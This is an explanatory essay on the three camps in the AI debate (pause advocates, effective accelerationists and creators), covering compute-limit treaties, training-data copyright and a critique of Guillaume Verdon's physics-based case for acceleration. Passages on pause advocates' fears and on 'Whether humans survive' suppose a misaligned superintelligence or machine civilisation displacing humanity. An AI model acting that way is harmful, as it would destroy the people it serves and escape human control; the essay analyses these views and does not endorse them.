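# Pause Advocates, Accelerationists and Creators: The Main Camps in the AI Debate

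## What the three camps disagree about

Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence comes from three groups. Safety advocates want companies to slow, pause or stop work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and their successors. Accelerationists want that work to go faster and with fewer rules. The best known of them belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022. Many writers, artists and musicians object that AI companies built their models from creative work without permission or payment.

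Press accounts tend to place the camps on a single spectrum. In November 2023, after the board of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the magazine Dazed put "doomers" at one end and believers in effective accelerationism at the other. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, has much the same two ends, with large technology companies in a cautious middle. The guide does not mention creators, who are hard to place on such a spectrum because a novelist can want payment when a company trains on her books without taking a position on how fast AI should advance.

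### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly simple processing units pass signals to one another. A training program finds these weights; engineers don't write them by hand. The program shows the model an example, measures how far its output misses the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

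*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building an AI system. Developers first gather text, images and sound from across the internet and clean them up. Pre-training on this material takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because pre-training needs so much data and computing power, it is especially affected by policies that change access to either one. Lawmakers can restrict or free up both inputs, and each camp cares about at least one of them.

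Pause advocates focus on computing power, or "compute". It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", treats the total number of these operations in training as a key determinant of what a large model can do. Chips are also well suited to inspection because they are expensive, their supply chain is concentrated, and a frontier project needs thousands of them.

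The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

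Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have forbidden it, although people could keep using existing models that are safe. Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest would allow a training run 250 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. People who call for a "pause" can therefore mean very different things. Limiting compute may also become less effective over time. Bengio and colleagues point to techniques that let a small model learn from a large one's outputs, and to training spread across many sites, both of which make a big central cluster less necessary.

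Creators care about the data used to train AI. Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights over it, including the right to license it, or let others use it, usually for payment. The Statement on AI Training of October 2024 puts creators' demand in a single sentence. It calls the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI (models that produce text, images or music) an unjust threat to livelihoods that "must not be permitted". Early signatories included the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and all five members of Radiohead (The Art Newspaper, 2024), and Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI training harms creators and society, argues AI pioneer* later put the total at nearly 50,000.

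The key word in that sentence is "unlicensed". The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a British alliance, takes the same position in its *Principles and Statement*, which asks for a "dynamic licensing market" rather than a halt. Whether training needs a licence at all is a legal question. In the United States, the answer depends largely on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

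Data is harder to police than chips. A data centre is easier to detect, because it fills a building and draws power, than the copying of a novel, which its author can't see. Bengio and colleagues also report that developers disclose little, and unevenly, about what they train on.

Accelerationists want both inputs unrestricted. Their model for computing power is Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), which requires government limits on the lawful private use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That wording is close to the toughest test American courts apply. Legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota have considered similar bills, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

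A sixteen-chip limit would have a hard time under such a law. Still, anyone who accepted that advanced AI might kill everyone would presumably call preventing that a compelling interest, so the wording sends the dispute back to the evidence about risk. (A state law would not bind the federal government in any case.)

The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the administration's belief that training AI on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. It also asks Congress to speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure and power generation, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Both positions favour developers, though the framework leaves the copyright question to the courts and encourages Congress to explore ways of compensating rights holders.

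### Three separate questions

People often run together how fast frontier AI should advance, which harm matters most, and who may decide. On a single line, an answer to one of these would more or less fix the answers to the others. It doesn't, which may be why McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, found a range of competing voices where others see two sides. The typical answers look like this:

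| | Pause advocates | Accelerationists | Creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast?** | Slower, or no further until it is safe | As fast as possible | Often no position |
| **Which harm?** | Extinction, or permanent loss of human control | Benefits that come late or never; rules that crush small firms | Lost income and lost control over their own work |
| **Who decides?** | Governments, by treaty | Developers and the market | The rights holder |

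Two of the camps take opposite positions on how fast AI should be developed. E/acc wants no restrictions, while the campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants no training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

Creators' organisations mostly decline to answer the question. The Creators Coalition on AI, which people from the film industry started, describes its principles as "not a full rejection of AI" (quoted in downthetubes, *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*). One of its founders, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, went further, calling the technology "super exciting" and saying the threat came from the big AI companies' business practices (HitRecord, *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of 40 organisations, opens its principles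 by saying that technology "has long empowered human expression" (Hypebot, *Human Artistry Campaign offers a positive roadmap for AI development*).

Creators' organisations want AI models to be trained on licensed work, so their position is not a midpoint between the other two camps, which disagree about speed. A model trained entirely on licensed work would meet their demand however soon it came out, and delaying an unlicensed one would not make it acceptable. Many individual artists, though, would be happy to see the whole technology go away.

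Pause advocates fear that companies will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and that people will not get a second try. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It is difficult because an automatic training process sets a model's weights. Scher and colleagues argue that, as a result, nobody can edit the weights by hand to give the model a particular goal, or say with any certainty how it will act in situations unlike the ones it trained on. Pause advocates see this as an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

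Accelerationists tend to regard this chain of reasoning as unscientific and too pessimistic. They think slower progress would do harm by withholding benefits. Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, makes a general case for technology using the example of mRNA vaccines, which saved millions of lives from Covid and may also work against pancreatic cancer. Accelerationists also worry about regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to keep competitors out. According to eNCA, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, presents safety rules as a threat to small companies that cannot afford to comply.

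A person's view of AI's dangers does not determine how fast they think it should be developed. Scher and colleagues write that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, war and the misuse of powerful AI, and that people may support one without worrying about misalignment. Someone can also take the risk of extinction seriously and still oppose a pause, if they think only the careful developers would stop.

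The camps also disagree about who should decide, a question that Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* puts near the centre of the debate. Pause advocates look to governments, but disagree about which ones. PauseAI wants every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty, with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China, arguing that an agreement works best when few parties have the power to change it. The difference might matter to citizens of countries such as Brazil or Nigeria, which would not start with a seat on that council.

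Accelerationists would rather have no such body. A supporter of the right-to-compute bills, quoted in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, recommended "leaving the market open and letting ideas compete". Creators believe the decision belongs to whoever holds the rights to a work. This is a property claim, and it would apply whether an AI company was racing ahead or proceeding carefully.

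### Where the camps came from

The worry about superintelligence is the oldest of the three causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Over the same period, longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, developed various arguments for how a badly designed AI could kill everyone. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* gives a critic's account of this history. The subject reached a wide public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, under the physicist Max Tegmark, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems, and thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk.

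E/acc took shape in online posts in 2022, partly in reaction to all this. Its best-known advocate wrote as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his real name, Guillaume Verdon. *Tech Strikes Back*, an article in The New Atlantis, found the movement clearer about its enemies, AI safety and effective altruism, than about its aims. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to AI safety.

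The artists' protests began over images. Stable Diffusion, a free program that turns written descriptions into pictures, went through public testing in the summer of 2022. In early December, AI-generated pictures appeared on the homepage of ArtStation, a site where professional artists show their portfolios. Users protested by uploading a red "no" sign over the letters "AI", as PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) reported at the time. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reports that within a week they had posted it thousands of times and it dominated the site's trending page.

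ArtStation declined to ban AI images but promised tags that would let artists allow or refuse the use of their work in training. The tags came too late for Stable Diffusion. Basic Income Today's *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation* pointed out that any ArtStation work in the model had been included long before, and the protest could not remove it. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the use of artists' work had received little attention compared with talk of extinction.

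### "Doomer" and "decel"

The words "doomer" and "decel" come mainly from opponents. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well end in catastrophe. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist". Smith describes it as derogatory slang from the e/acc community for anyone who wants to slow technological progress, and adds that most of the people it covers would not see themselves that way. Truthdig's critic suspects a play on "incel". The word has since spread beyond its inventors, and Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines it neutrally, as a person who believes that technology is moving fast enough to cause very serious problems and that society should deliberately slow it down.

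Some people in the safety camp dislike the word "doomer". *Some reasons to not say doomer* argues that the word makes an identity out of a conclusion that a person bases on evidence and could drop, and that identities make people tribal and worse at thinking.

The word is also imprecise. The eNCA guide uses it for both Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei. Both men warn that AI could be catastrophic, but Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies building frontier models. The e/acc movement, by contrast, chose its own name, though the name began as a jab at effective altruism.

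## The physical and evolutionary argument for effective accelerationism

The earliest known reference to effective accelerationism is in a newsletter from May 2022. Four people wrote it under the names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. @BasedBeffJezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In December 2023, Forbes matched Verdon's voice to recordings of "Jezos", and he confirmed that they were the same person.

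The "accelerationism" in the name goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society. E/acc took from Land the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, along with the expectation that it is heading for a "technocapital singularity", a point where technology and markets transform everything. The two part ways over what the process is for. Land is mostly interested in how capitalism optimises itself and wears away the existing social order. Verdon wants it to produce a larger civilisation and to spread consciousness beyond Earth. (Land has expressed support for e/acc anyway.)

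Verdon also added physics. He set it out in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that he described as "quickly put together". The list jumps around, but the argument in it goes roughly like this:

1. Matter in a flow of energy tends to arrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and turns it into entropy. Physics makes futures of this kind exponentially more likely.
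2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this one process.
3. Varied competitors adapt to a changing world better than central control does.
4. Minds do not have to be biological, and conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones.
5. So people should speed the process up, whatever the resulting minds are made of.

Verdon bases his claim about matter on work by the chemist Gavin Crooks and the physicist Jeremy England. He bases his claim about competition on a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. All three results are real science, so readers can check whether they support his conclusions.

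### What Crooks proved

Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of atoms fit the same outward description. It rises when energy spreads out as heat. Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the chemical energy in sugar, and dissipating it means turning it into heat.

Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, gives the example of a gas in a cylinder, surrounded by a "heat bath" that stays at one temperature. Someone pushes the piston in at a steady speed, which produces some entropy. The amount varies from one attempt to the next because the molecules start in different positions. The reverse experiment starts with the compressed gas and pulls the piston out at the same speed. Crooks proved that

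P(forward, +ω) / P(reverse, −ω) = exp(ω)

Here ω is an amount of entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The top of the fraction is the probability that pushing the piston in produces that much entropy. The bottom is the probability that pulling it out removes the same amount. If ω is 10, the ratio is about 22,000. If ω is 100, it is more than 10⁴³, which is why nobody sees large processes run in reverse.

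Unusually, the theorem holds for systems very far from equilibrium. For it to apply, the random motion must have no memory, each microscopic path must be reversible, and the process must begin and end either in equilibrium or in a steady state that looks the same in both directions of time.

The exponential in Verdon's argument is real, but it compares a process with its own reversal, while Verdon needs to compare two different futures. For a single microscopic path, the chance of reaching an outcome equals the chance of the reverse path multiplied by exp(heat released), with the heat in units of temperature. Comparing two outcomes therefore also requires knowing how likely their reverse paths are, which Crooks's theorem does not determine. Suppose outcome A releases 20 units of heat and outcome B releases 10, which favors A by a factor of 22,000. If A's reverse path is 3.3 million times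 less likely than B's, B is still about 150 times more likely than A.

### England's limit on self-replication

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, asked how much heat a living thing has to give off in order to copy itself. He imagined a single *E. coli* bacterium in warm broth, which after one division time has become two. He derived the inequality

β⟨Q⟩ + ln π + ΔS ≥ 0

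⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released into the surroundings, and β is one divided by the temperature, so β⟨Q⟩ is the entropy added to the surroundings. ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. π is the probability that the system goes back from two bacteria to one within a division time, with the other bacterium turning back into food. This probability is extremely small, so ln π is a large negative number. The other two terms must be large enough to offset it, which sets a minimum on the heat released by copying that doesn't undo itself.

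England used how slowly protein bonds break (about 600 years each) and how quickly the bacterium divides (20 minutes) to estimate the minimum heat it must release to copy itself. His estimate was at most about 85 units of heat for every protein bond in the cell. Real *E. coli* releases about 220, less than three times the minimum.

He also compared RNA with DNA. He estimated that an RNA molecule that copies itself every hour has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA is far more durable, so it would have to release 16 to copy itself at the same speed, more than the reaction can supply. England found this intriguing because other researchers had argued on different grounds that life began with RNA.

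These results set a minimum for how much heat is released. They don't show that things that release more heat are more likely to exist, just as the minimum fuel for a flight doesn't show that planes that burn more fuel fly more often. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's relation again from different assumptions and thought it rested on serious physical ideas. He cautiously wrote that a replicator that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster". England was impressed by how little heat the bacterium wastes. Verdon has nearly the opposite reaction, calling it thermodynamically "more optimal" to have more living things that turn free energy into entropy faster.

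There is also a dispute about the best-known form of the result. England's published paper of 2013 stated it as

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Δs is the entropy produced in making one copy, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which each one falls back into its original ingredients. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no replicator can have both of these rates as fixed numbers per individual. If an existing copy helps to assemble a new one, it must also help to take copies apart, by the same reaction running backwards. That backward reaction needs two copies to meet, so it speeds up faster than the population grows.

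Real replicators mostly decay by some route other than replication in reverse. An RNA strand reacts with water and leaves different fragments, and a bacterium dies. Kolchinsky put the death rate of *E. coli* into the formula and got a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, less than the cell dissipates by breaking down one molecule of ATP, its fuel. England himself estimates that a division produces 330 billion units, so the minimum is too low to be informative about the bacterium. Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality behind the formula and rejects only its use as a law connecting heat to growth and decay.

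### Which of two outcomes is more likely

England's later work comes closer to what Verdon needs. He called the idea "dissipative adaptation", and Verdon uses the same term. It is that matter under an outside driving force will often drift into shapes that are good at absorbing work from that particular force, even if nothing in it can reproduce. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked directly which of two outcomes, A or B, is more likely. With some simplifying assumptions, their answer is

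ln[p(A)/p(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln r + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. The quantity r is the chance of returning from the outcome to the start. It reflects how easy the outcome is to reach, because a low barrier speeds up travel in both directions. Ψ is the average heat released along the way, and Φ reflects how much that heat varies between attempts.

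Only Ψ matches Verdon's tendency. An outcome with a very high Ψ can still be unlikely because it is hard to reach, because few arrangements correspond to it, or because the amount of heat released varies widely. Perunov and his co-authors point this out and distinguish their result from older proposals that nature simply maximises entropy production.

They also give an example in which the tendency does appear. A particle sits in the middle of a row of three places, with equal barriers to the left and right. An outside force makes the left-hand place and its barrier rise and fall quickly. The particle then tends to jump left when the barrier is low, and it releases heat when it lands. Jumps to the right release none, so the more likely direction is also the one that dissipates more. But the researchers had to make the chance of jumping back the same on both sides to get this result, and that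 condition need not hold in real systems.

Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same criticism in general terms. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than other paths from the same starting point. He cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which absorbing work pushed a toy chemical system into new states that were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones.

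Some physicists read England's work the way Verdon does. The 2019 review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* concludes from England's inequality that systems are more likely to follow trajectories with higher dissipation. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) argues that driven systems select the most dissipative history.

Others think this leaves out too much. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) notes that principles of maximum entropy production generally hold only close to equilibrium, and living things are not close to it. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) gives an example of a system with two states, where predicting which state it will occupy more requires knowing the details of how fast it moves between them. An engineer could build the system to favor either one. *Entropy and Frenesy*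 (2026) says that dissipation drives a system, but the "narrow doors" it can escape through determine which structure it ends up in.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument, mainly because England's own group wrote down the other three terms. Even the favourable reading isn't obviously a reason to move fast. If selection acts on whole histories, a system may dissipate less for a while on the way to a state that dissipates far more, as *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* allows. A supporter of a pause could argue that slowing AI development would have the same effect.

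### Life, intelligence and capitalism as one process

Even if matter did tend towards greater dissipation, Verdon would still have to show that life, minds and markets are examples of this tendency. High dissipation does not distinguish them well from other things, because a planet of bare rock also turns sunlight into heat, and a forest fire uses up free energy much faster than the forest did.

Natural selection also often favours organisms that use less energy. An animal that needs less food may survive a winter that kills its neighbours. The same review that takes the strong reading of England is mostly about how molecular machines make good use of dissipation or avoid it, on the grounds that evolution should favour machines that perform well. The adaptation that Perunov and colleagues describe does not involve reproduction, so it is hard to see evolution as merely a special case of it.

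When the *Notes* turn to capitalism, they move from "free energy" to "utility/energy" and then to "utility", as though these were the same. Free energy is a physical quantity measured in joules, while utility is what people want. A company that sells a chip using half the power may do very well because its customers' electricity bills go down. Growing economies have generally used more energy because of what people buy and what energy costs, and Crooks's theorem describes neither. In footnotes, the *Notes* credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence, which seems to be the real source of this part of the argument.

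### Fisher's theorem

Verdon's case for competition begins with Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. He states the theorem more broadly than Fisher did, saying that average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, and concludes that keeping variance high is the key to adaptability.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, states it precisely. Fitness is, roughly, success in leaving descendants. Each gene has an average effect on fitness, b, and a frequency in the population, p. From one generation to the next, average fitness w̄ changes by

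Δw̄ = Σ b Δp + Σ p′ Δb

where p′ is the new frequency. In the first sum, genes become more or less common while their effects stay the same. In the second, the effects themselves change, perhaps because the climate is different or because the other genes around them are. Fisher's theorem covers only the first sum. It equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, if average fitness starts at 1. That is the variation left when each individual's score is just the total of its genes' separate average effects. It excludes luck and upbringing, and also the special effects of particular combinations of genes.

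The second sum can be negative, and it can wipe out the first. Fisher knew this. In 1941 he stated emphatically that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a fuller equation that Fisher published ten pages after the theorem:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is mean fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, and D is the rate at which the environment gets worse. M/C, where C is a constant, represents crowding. Fisher seems to have included the equation to keep readers from thinking that his theorem predicts endless improvement.

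Fisher expected the gains and losses to roughly cancel out. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), the total change in fitness tends to stay close to zero. *Host–parasite coevolution* notes that Fisher thought other species were probably a more important cause of this than the climate. When a host evolves better defences, its parasites evolve better ways around them.

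Verdon is right that selection cannot improve anything without heritable variation, but it doesn't follow that more variance makes a population better off.

### From genes to firms

Part of the mathematics of natural selection does not require genes, so it can also apply to companies. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) considers any set of types that grow in proportion to their numbers and defines a type's "fitness" as its growth rate. If the growth rates are constant, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness.

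If two firms of equal size grow at 2% and 6% a year, their average growth rate is 4% and the variance is 0.0004. In the first year, the average rises by about 0.04 percentage points because the faster firm becomes a larger share of the total. As that share keeps growing, the variance shrinks and the average levels off near 6%. Selection uses up variety, and somebody has to keep inventing new things to replace it. This fits Verdon's emphasis on freedom to experiment fairly well.

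Growth rates in real markets don't stay constant. If the two firms run out of new customers, both slow down, and their average growth rate falls however much the two rates differ. Baez proved more generally that, even in such cases, the variance in growth rates determines how fast the mix of types changes, though that change may or may not be progress.

Economists have taken the analogy seriously. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, applied Fisher's principle to competing firms and found that increasing returns alter how selection works. A firm with increasing returns becomes more efficient as it grows, so an early lead can matter more than a better product. Frontier AI may well be such an industry, since leading models are so expensive to build. If so, the market could lose its variety even without regulation.

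In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) showed in a theoretical model that market selection, the economists' version of survival of the fittest, favours firms that maximise profit. But the long-run behaviour of their markets did not match the standard models in which every firm maximises profit.

A firm's fitness also differs from the good it does. A company can grow by making better medicines or by hiding the side effects of bad ones. Still, markets have an advantage over Fisher's hosts and parasites, because when two firms compete away each other's profits, their customers usually gain.

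### The case against central control

Verdon has better reasons to distrust regulators than the one from Fisher. He says that officials work with simple models of what their rules will do, that information gets distorted on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Even a state that watched everyone, he argues, would fail if it could only use models that humans understand. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related case against central planning in the 1940s without relying on thermodynamics.

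These are good arguments against trying to steer an entire economy, but they are weaker against a rule that forbids one thing. Governments took lead out of petrol without predicting everything drivers would do in response. And if civilisation is too chaotic for a regulator to foresee the effects of a rule, it is presumably also too chaotic for Verdon to foresee that faster AI will turn out well.

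Variety in the rules themselves might also count as good. In a footnote, Verdon is enthusiastic about an "archipelago" of new states with different forms of government, competing for members and money. By that logic, some states could be cautious about AI and others reckless, and everyone could see which did better. The same logic counts against the worldwide treaty that PauseAI wants.

The main disagreement with pause advocates is about whether anyone would survive an AI failure. Selection works by trying many things and dropping the ones that fail, so it requires survivors. When a start-up goes bankrupt, for example, its rivals learn from it. Pause advocates think a misaligned superintelligence would leave no survivors, so competition would have nothing left to select from. People who expect AI failures to be more like bankruptcies have much less reason to worry. Fisher's theorem doesn't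 show which view is right.

### From what happens to what people should do

The *Notes* say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. Even if that bias exists, it only describes what tends to happen. In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Verdon's argument faces this objection, which philosophers call the is–ought problem.

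A commenter on Verdon's post put the objection well with an analogy. Your mother's doctor could treat her cancer but refuses, because it is the "will of the universe" that she die and her body feed younger living things. He then spends the appointment explaining how soil bacteria process nitrogen. He may be right about the nitrogen, but nobody would accept that as a reason to leave the cancer untreated.

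The commenter is attacking the form of Verdon's argument. A supporter of e/acc might reply that the comparison is unfair because Verdon wants more life and would surely treat the patient, but this doesn't answer the objection. If "nature tends towards this" is a reason to help it along, it is a reason in the doctor's case too. Otherwise, Verdon needs to say why a bigger and smarter civilisation is worth having.

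In the post, Verdon writes about keeping "the light of consciousness" going and about the benefits people would miss if civilisation stood still. Someone who thinks conscious life is good, and that more of it is better, has a reason to want growth. This is a respectable view, and many effective altruists hold something like it. But that reason comes from valuing conscious life, and the physics could at most show that the goal is achievable. The view also leaves open how fast to go, because a person who wants as much conscious life as possible over billions of years has a strong reason not to risk ending it early.

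Verdon appears to have kept the physics in his original case and added other arguments to it. By late 2023 he described the aim as climbing the "Kardashev gradient", after a scale that ranks civilisations by their energy use. This makes the goal measurable, but the commenter could still ask why using more energy is good. *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Hsu's later interview for the documentary *Machine God*, includes a chapter of about 23 minutes called "EAC Physics Framework". Another chapter has "hyperstition" in its title, a word from Land's circle for a fiction that helps to make itself real. A shorter chapter covers "doomers" and the centralisation of power, a more political complaint that doesn't depend on a theory of entropy.

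### Unconscious minds

Some people who like the idea of intelligence spreading through the universe fear that the machines that spread might be clever but feel nothing, leaving nobody to enjoy it. Philosophers call such beings "zombies". Verdon tells readers not to worry, because zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious minds. He also thinks consciousness appears naturally once intelligence is large and complex enough.

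He offers no evidence for either claim. The best argument for them is probably that evolution gave humans consciousness, so it must have been useful, or at least the easiest route to human abilities. That may be right about brains, but it is less convincing about machines, whose designers start from different materials and can take different routes. Chess programs beat every human player and show no sign of consciousness. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years without any obvious inner life, though they are only a partial counterexample because Verdon's claim is about higher intelligence.

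Crooks and England's work doesn't show that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones either. Their equations contain heat, entropy and probabilities, which would all be the same for a conscious system and an unconscious one that behaved identically. Even if conscious minds did win, they might not be happy, because competition could just as well favour minds that are anxious and never satisfied.

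If Verdon is wrong about zombies, developing AI at full speed could lead to the loss of what he says he wants to preserve.

### Whether humans survive

Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biology as the material that life and minds are made of. He contrasts this with transhumanism, the project of improving humans through technology, and calls himself a post-humanist. He thinks intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars, and that insisting on the human form will one day look like believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. He also writes that humans would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared the new species branching off from it.

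The point about ancestors is true but not very reassuring, because everyone now alive, including pause advocates, is in the ancestors' position. Humans are glad that earlier species gave way to them, but those species might have preferred to carry on if they had been able to consider it.

Critics conclude that Verdon would accept human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that he and Verdon might have little to debate, because they seem to expect similar outcomes and disagree only about whether those outcomes are good. Verdon's defenders call this a misreading. They say that he values consciousness, that a world with less of it would be worse by his own standard, and that he expects markets to prevent a massacre because killing billions of people would destroy enormous value. On this account, e/acc is a bet that competition will align AI without anyone having to solve alignment first.

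That bet depends on humans remaining valuable to the systems around them. Markets protect people who have something to sell or who own property that others must respect. If machines did every job better and more cheaply, and no longer needed human permission to use land and energy, market forces alone would give them little reason to keep humans alive. A machine civilisation that had replaced humanity could still capture huge amounts of free energy, so it would be a success by the standard of the "will of the universe".

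People can be open to non-biological minds without accepting this view. Plenty of people who worry about AI safety would happily live as a computer simulation of their own brain, and many of them think a conscious machine would matter morally. But they want the people alive now to have a say in what comes next and to survive it. Most people who put "e/acc" in their social media profiles probably want that too, and use the label to mean that they like technology and distrust regulators.

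## Acceleration as a political programme and its critics

Effective accelerationism became a political programme largely through investors. The best known is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In October 2023 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the firm's website. The essay is about 5,200 words long and ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", including Beff Jezos and Nick Land. Andreessen reached much the same conclusion as Verdon but based his argument on economics.

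### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Population growth is slowing and resources have limits, so Andreessen concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He thinks free markets are the best way to develop it, because no central planner could gather everything that millions of buyers and sellers know. In his view, cheap energy and artificial intelligence would then reinforce each other until most goods became abundant.

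Economists would accept much of this. In 1957, Robert Solow estimated that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. He counted everything that extra machinery couldn't explain, including better schooling. But this kind of growth is compatible with regulation. In 1938, during the period Solow studied, Congress began requiring drug companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. VentureBeat summarised Andreessen as claiming that technology and free markets will "invariably" make society better, which is much stronger than anything Solow found. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements, but objected to applying accelerationism to existential risk from AI.

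The manifesto gave the movement a more human goal than Verdon's. Andreessen writes of the "techno-capital machine" that "it may be the most pro-human thing there is", a passage that *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) quotes. Jones (2023) highlighted in Fortune his hope that the population will grow to 50 billion or more and then spread to other planets. Voters are presumably more likely to support that than a future without people.

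The manifesto also lists its enemies. Prospect quotes several, including "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that a new technology should be held back until there is good reason to think it safe. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* quotes Andreessen as writing that the enemies were "not bad people—but rather bad ideas". The article's title refers to his claim that slowing AI kills people. But some of these ideas are also people's jobs. "Trust and safety", also on the list, is the usual name for the teams that remove scams and child abuse images from websites.

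### What regulators can know

The manifesto is mostly a statement of belief. When accelerationists argue against particular rules, they tend to use two more practical arguments. One is about knowledge:

1. To write a good rule for a new technology, a regulator must know which uses will do harm and which will turn out to be valuable.
2. Engineers, companies and customers each hold a little of that knowledge, and much of it doesn't exist until somebody has tried the technology.
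3. Bad rules are hard to notice, because nobody sees the products that never came out.
4. So people should be free to build, and governments should deal with harms as they appear.

Recent history gives the argument some support. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have since released many such models without the catastrophe that pause advocates fear, and GPT-4 now looks modest. Pause advocates can reply that surviving these models is little evidence that we would survive a superintelligence.

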